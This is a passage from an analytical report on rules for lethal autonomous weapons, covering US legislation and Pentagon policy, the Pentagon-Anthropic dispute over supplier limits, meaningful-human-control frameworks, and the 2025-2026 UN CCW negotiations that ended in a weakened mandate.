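Congress has mostly asked for information. A law for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons for it. The following year's law requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The law for fiscal 2026 adds a duty to notify Congress of any waiver. Members can use this information to ask questions or withhold money, but notification doesn't stop a weapon from entering service.

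The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its bill for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require weapons to let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. According to NOTUS, the bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law, require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

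The main advantage of a law is that the Pentagon couldn't rewrite or waive it alone. But the Senate bill doesn't define human judgement more precisely than the directive does, and "ultimate responsibility" might require very little. A commander who launches a drone and accepts the blame for whatever it does is responsible for the attack, even if they have no way to stop it.

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text based on its own bill and the one the House passed in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on standards for autonomous weapons used against small drones and on the autonomy of unmanned ships. The Senate committee's rules on human judgement will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that both chambers pass and the president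 signs.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also wants Congress to authorise an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the target date for the command's initial operations is 1 October 2027.

### Whether a supplier can set limits

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

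For engagement control, the dispute matters because a supplier's restriction adds a condition that the armed forces don't control:

attack permitted = government permission AND supplier permission

NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can make exceptions of up to a year.

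The government has a strong case against remote switches. A crew under missile attack can't wait for a company's approval, and voters can't remove the company's managers. But the directive is the Pentagon's own rule, so if suppliers have no say, few limits on autonomous firing other than the law come from outside the department. A supplier may also know better than its customer how often its software makes mistakes.

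A restriction that the supplier and the government accept before delivery is less of a problem than a switch the supplier controls afterwards. For example, a company could build in a block on attacking hospitals, and the government could test and approve it. The memorandum seems to allow this. An agreed restriction doesn't help if the two sides disagree over whether a weapon should fire autonomously at all. The company can then decline the contract, but if another supplier accepts it, only Congress or the courts can impose a limit from outside.

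### Supporters and critics

Supporters see the directive as a practical way to get autonomous weapons into service safely. In 2023 several told Breaking Defense that the flow chart and the working group would help programme managers without imposing major new limits. An engineer who knows which officials must approve a weapon, and what they will ask, can design for their questions from the start. But by saying that the directive imposes no major new limits, supporters also concede a point to critics who want firm prohibitions, which the directive does not contain.

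The order to rewrite the directive has drawn criticism from people who value the existing text. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to attacks on friendly troops and on civilians in countries that host US bases. An adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack so that the host country would restrict or close the bases. The danger Gallego describes would come from cutting the tests against adversaries who use decoys and false signals, since 90 days is long enough to edit the 24-page document itself.

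Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that the armed forces would put reliability first in the weapons they deploy. That is plausible for weapons that might hit their own side, since soldiers don't want to use them. It is less reassuring about the risk to civilians, who have no part in deciding which weapons to field. Horowitz also thought Congress could make a difference by legislating the human role in decisions to use force. Senator Mike Rounds pointed out that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months, which supports the yearly reviews that NSPM-11 requires.

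Other critics think the directive covers too little, because it applies to weapon systems and may not cover software that only proposes targets. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. A missile that flew where its operator sent it would have met the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. If the rules treated targeting software as part of the weapon, testers could require the software to show the age of its data and to withhold a target until someone had rechecked it.

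## The United Nations talks on human control

Directive 3000.09 binds only US forces. For more than ten years, states have discussed common rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single member state can block a decision.

Much of the debate has been about "meaningful human control", the demand that humans understand and influence an attack enough to be responsible for it. Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control*, explain that the phrase mostly refers to a minimum threshold of control, and that its content stayed open to encourage discussion and agreement. Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group, proposed four elements: predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement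 with the potential to intervene, and accountability. The group also worried that states would stretch the meaning of "an attack". If a drone's week-long search of a district counts as one attack, a commander can approve dozens of strikes in one decision.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) turned the phrase into two design requirements. They started from "guidance control", an idea from debates about free will. Roughly, people have this control over an action if it comes from their own decision-making and that decision-making would respond to a good reason to act differently.

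The first requirement, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, is that the outcome can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

A weapon with a veto button can fail the tracking condition in two ways. If the operator sees a cyclist beside the target but the time to veto has run out or the link is jammed, the weapon doesn't respond to the operator's reason for stopping. If the operator has time but the screen shows a Tornado as a missile, the weapon responds to the operator, whose decision rests on false information. In the first worked example, the operator let 52% of wrong attacks go ahead under veto control. By this rough measure of tracking, the weapon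 and operator together respond to a good reason to hold fire less than half of the time.

The tracing condition fails when the weapon's operator doesn't understand it. In the F/A-18 shootdown, for example, the tactical director didn't realise, by Hawley's account, what the order to the launchers would do. The programmers knew how the software classified tracks, but they weren't in Iraq and couldn't know which order would come next.

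A weapon can also meet one condition without the other. An expert may perfectly understand a drone that has no radio receiver, but can't recall it if a ceasefire begins after launch. A gun controlled by a well-trained neural network might nearly always hold fire when it should, even though nobody can explain why.

The two conditions are more useful than the phrase alone because engineers can test for them, for example by replacing a tank with an ambulance in a trial and counting how often the attack stops. But Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven present them as necessary, not sufficient. Someone still has to decide which reasons are relevant and how often a weapon is allowed to fail to respond to them.

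### The December 2025 draft

In 2023 the CCW's members asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who kept a "rolling text" of possible rules.

The *Rolling text* of the GGE on LAWS (2025), dated 18 December, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of meaningful human control. Not everyone welcomed the change. UNODA's (2026) programme for the group's last session includes a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", and the ICRC kept the older phrase in the title of its November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

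The draft covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The word "can" makes the definition depend on what the weapon is able to do, whereas the Pentagon's categories depend on intention. A drone that can attack alone but is required to wait for approval would seem to fall under the draft, though not necessarily under the Pentagon's senior review. The word "identify" was more contentious. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair restored it and, to address concerns that it would narrow the definition, added that a weapon still counts if a human sets the parameters of its targets.

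Several of the draft's measures would limit a weapon's permission to fire:

| Measure | Effect on permission |
|---|---|
| Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | A person makes the legal assessment |
| Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Permission runs out, but each state picks the figures |
| Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention | The weapon can't extend its own permission |
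| Make timely deactivation possible "and/or" build in self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | A person or a mechanism can end the mission |
| Keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects | The weapon has no permission outside the boundary or against other objects |

None of these measures requires consent control, or even veto control. The draft also lists them only as steps that states "should" take. It uses firmer language for its prohibitions, including a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires.

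The limit on the number of engagements goes beyond the Pentagon's limits on time and area. Suppose 5% of a drone's attacks hit the wrong target. The chance of at least one wrong attack is 14% (1 − 0.95³) if the drone may attack three times before it needs new permission, and 64% if it may attack 20 times. A cap also limits the damage when the error rate is much higher than expected. A time limit does this less reliably because a drone can find many targets in ten minutes.

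The "and/or" in the deactivation clause leaves a large gap. A state could satisfy the clause by fitting a drone that has no receiver, like those from Zaporizhzhia, with a timer that disarms it after an hour, even though nobody could call it off before then. The ICRC wants effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation, with self-destruction only "where necessary". That order of priority is better for weapons used near civilians. For a torpedo far out at sea, which may be unable to receive a command, a timer is a reasonable substitute.

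The draft also addresses some of the problems that Patriot crews had in 2003. Under it, states should provide understandable interfaces and training in what the autonomous functions can and can't do, and take measures to reduce automation bias "as much as possible".

### What the experts removed in 2026

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). By then, states had removed or softened several of the December measures.

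| Subject | December 2025 draft | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Restrict use to military objects | Gone by the July draft |
| Manufacture and transfer | Refrain from making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Deleted on 3 September |
| Understanding | Ensure that commanders and operators understand the weapon's abilities and limits | Ensure that people can understand its use and effects |
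| Mission parameters | Weapon can't significantly change them without human intervention | Missing from the adopted report |
| Modified weapons | Review changes that significantly affect targeting | Missing from the adopted report |

The first change came before September, in the July draft. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that this draft no longer limited autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, which can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon given permission to attack the bus while it carried soldiers might hit it after the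 civilians had returned.

The chair explained the next two changes to delegates on 3 September, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept "shall" in the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. In den Bosch therefore deleted the paragraph and left the subject to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion, and Armenia had wanted the text to cover transfers.

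In den Bosch softened the wording on understanding, saying that understanding is difficult to ensure. That is true, but the new wording weakens the link to a responsible person. An army could comply by writing a clear manual, even if its operators never read it.

France named the other two omissions a week later at a preparatory meeting for the review conference, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Both omissions matter for software that changes often. The adopted report does not specifically call for lawyers to review a weapon again after an update, such as one that alters what a drone recognises as a truck. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already review new weapons, but they can disagree over when an updated weapon becomes a new one.

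It is less clear who asked for each change. At the same meeting, Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that "a few delegations" had proposed at the last minute, but it did not name the delegations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) attributes the weakening to those two countries. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) also reported their opposition on the final day. The United States itself said the group had run out of time to agree on reviews of modified weapons and on how existing law applies.

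The adopted report still contains a definition, prohibitions and a requirement for human judgement and control. Italy told the meeting that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly". If so, a commander who sets a drone's search area and then loses contact with the drone might still count as controlling it. Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, and noted that the report isn't binding. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

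### The review conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Support for a treaty had grown during the year. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text, including 66 CCW members. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

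Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes the 98 states more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A two-thirds rule would have let 86 of the 128 members start negotiations, but the conference required consensus, so the majority had to keep rewriting its proposal until Russia and the United States would accept it.

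Løvold's account of the closed meetings shows how the wording changed:

| Date | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday 21 November, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
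| Saturday 21 November, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia had already blocked the agenda on Monday. By Friday, its head of delegation was reportedly telling others that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Russia also reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions", and the final text dropped both that phrase and "negotiate".

The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to produce the instrument. States will decide only after it is drafted whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) is less enthusiastic.

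The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than the hours spent on it suggest, because Russia could have blocked the result of a negotiation too. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" seems worse. With those words in the mandate, a state that wanted only a list of good practices would have had to explain why its proposal met the agreed task.

### Why they disagree

Russia told the September meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons, and said it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It believes autonomous weapons can reduce the harm that war does, an argument close to Arkin's. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose the form of that control. At the review conference, it cited its own earlier paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance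 humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

The United States also emphasises existing law, but focuses more on working out what that law requires. In September its delegation asked for a multi-year mandate with more meeting time, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about what states already do. It warned that the technology is changing quickly and praised the new definition's flexibility. In November it favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist.

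The states that want a treaty reply that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group at the conference. Austria wants legal clarity, because it fears that a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law. It also said that another round of discussion wouldn't settle the remaining disputes. Panama proposed limiting the experts to five days of meetings if they got the same kind of mandate again.

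Existing law leaves a gap because it imposes a duty to cancel an unlawful attack without specifying that a weapon must be able to receive the order. Under the same treaties, Russia could argue that a drone without a receiver is lawful if its planners took care beforehand, and Austria could argue the opposite. A specific rule on deactivation would settle the question. The US point about detail is fair, though, since a single rule for all weapons would have to work for a torpedo as well as for a drone over a city. Subgroups might be a good way to draft such rules if their members intended to finish them.

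India took a position between the two sides. It called the agreed elements a strong foundation but wanted more time for deliberation. It also said that rules should not stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

The Red Cross wants the treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by people or whose target profile represents people, which the experts' text never did. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects police forces to use them, and armed groups and criminals to acquire them.

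That ban alone would not have covered the drone in Zaporizhzhia if, as investigators believe, it was looking for propane tanks. The Red Cross's other proposal, to limit targets to objects that are military objectives by nature, would have covered it. That limit would also rule out some lawful autonomous attacks, such as one on a house that the enemy is using as a command post. A person could still order that attack with a non-autonomous weapon, and should first check that the enemy is still using the house, since it is a lawful target only during that use.

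After the conference, the Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said armies were already deploying the technology and that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Her campaign criticised the decision for postponing a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states will have to pursue one outside the CCW. Governments did this in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty after CCW states had agreed only to restrict them. Russia and the United States never joined that treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left it because they want mines to defend their borders. South Africa supports a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks, because the CCW brings together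 states with very different security interests and military technology. A separate treaty could adopt a strict rule on deactivation much sooner, but it would not bind Russia unless Russia joined.
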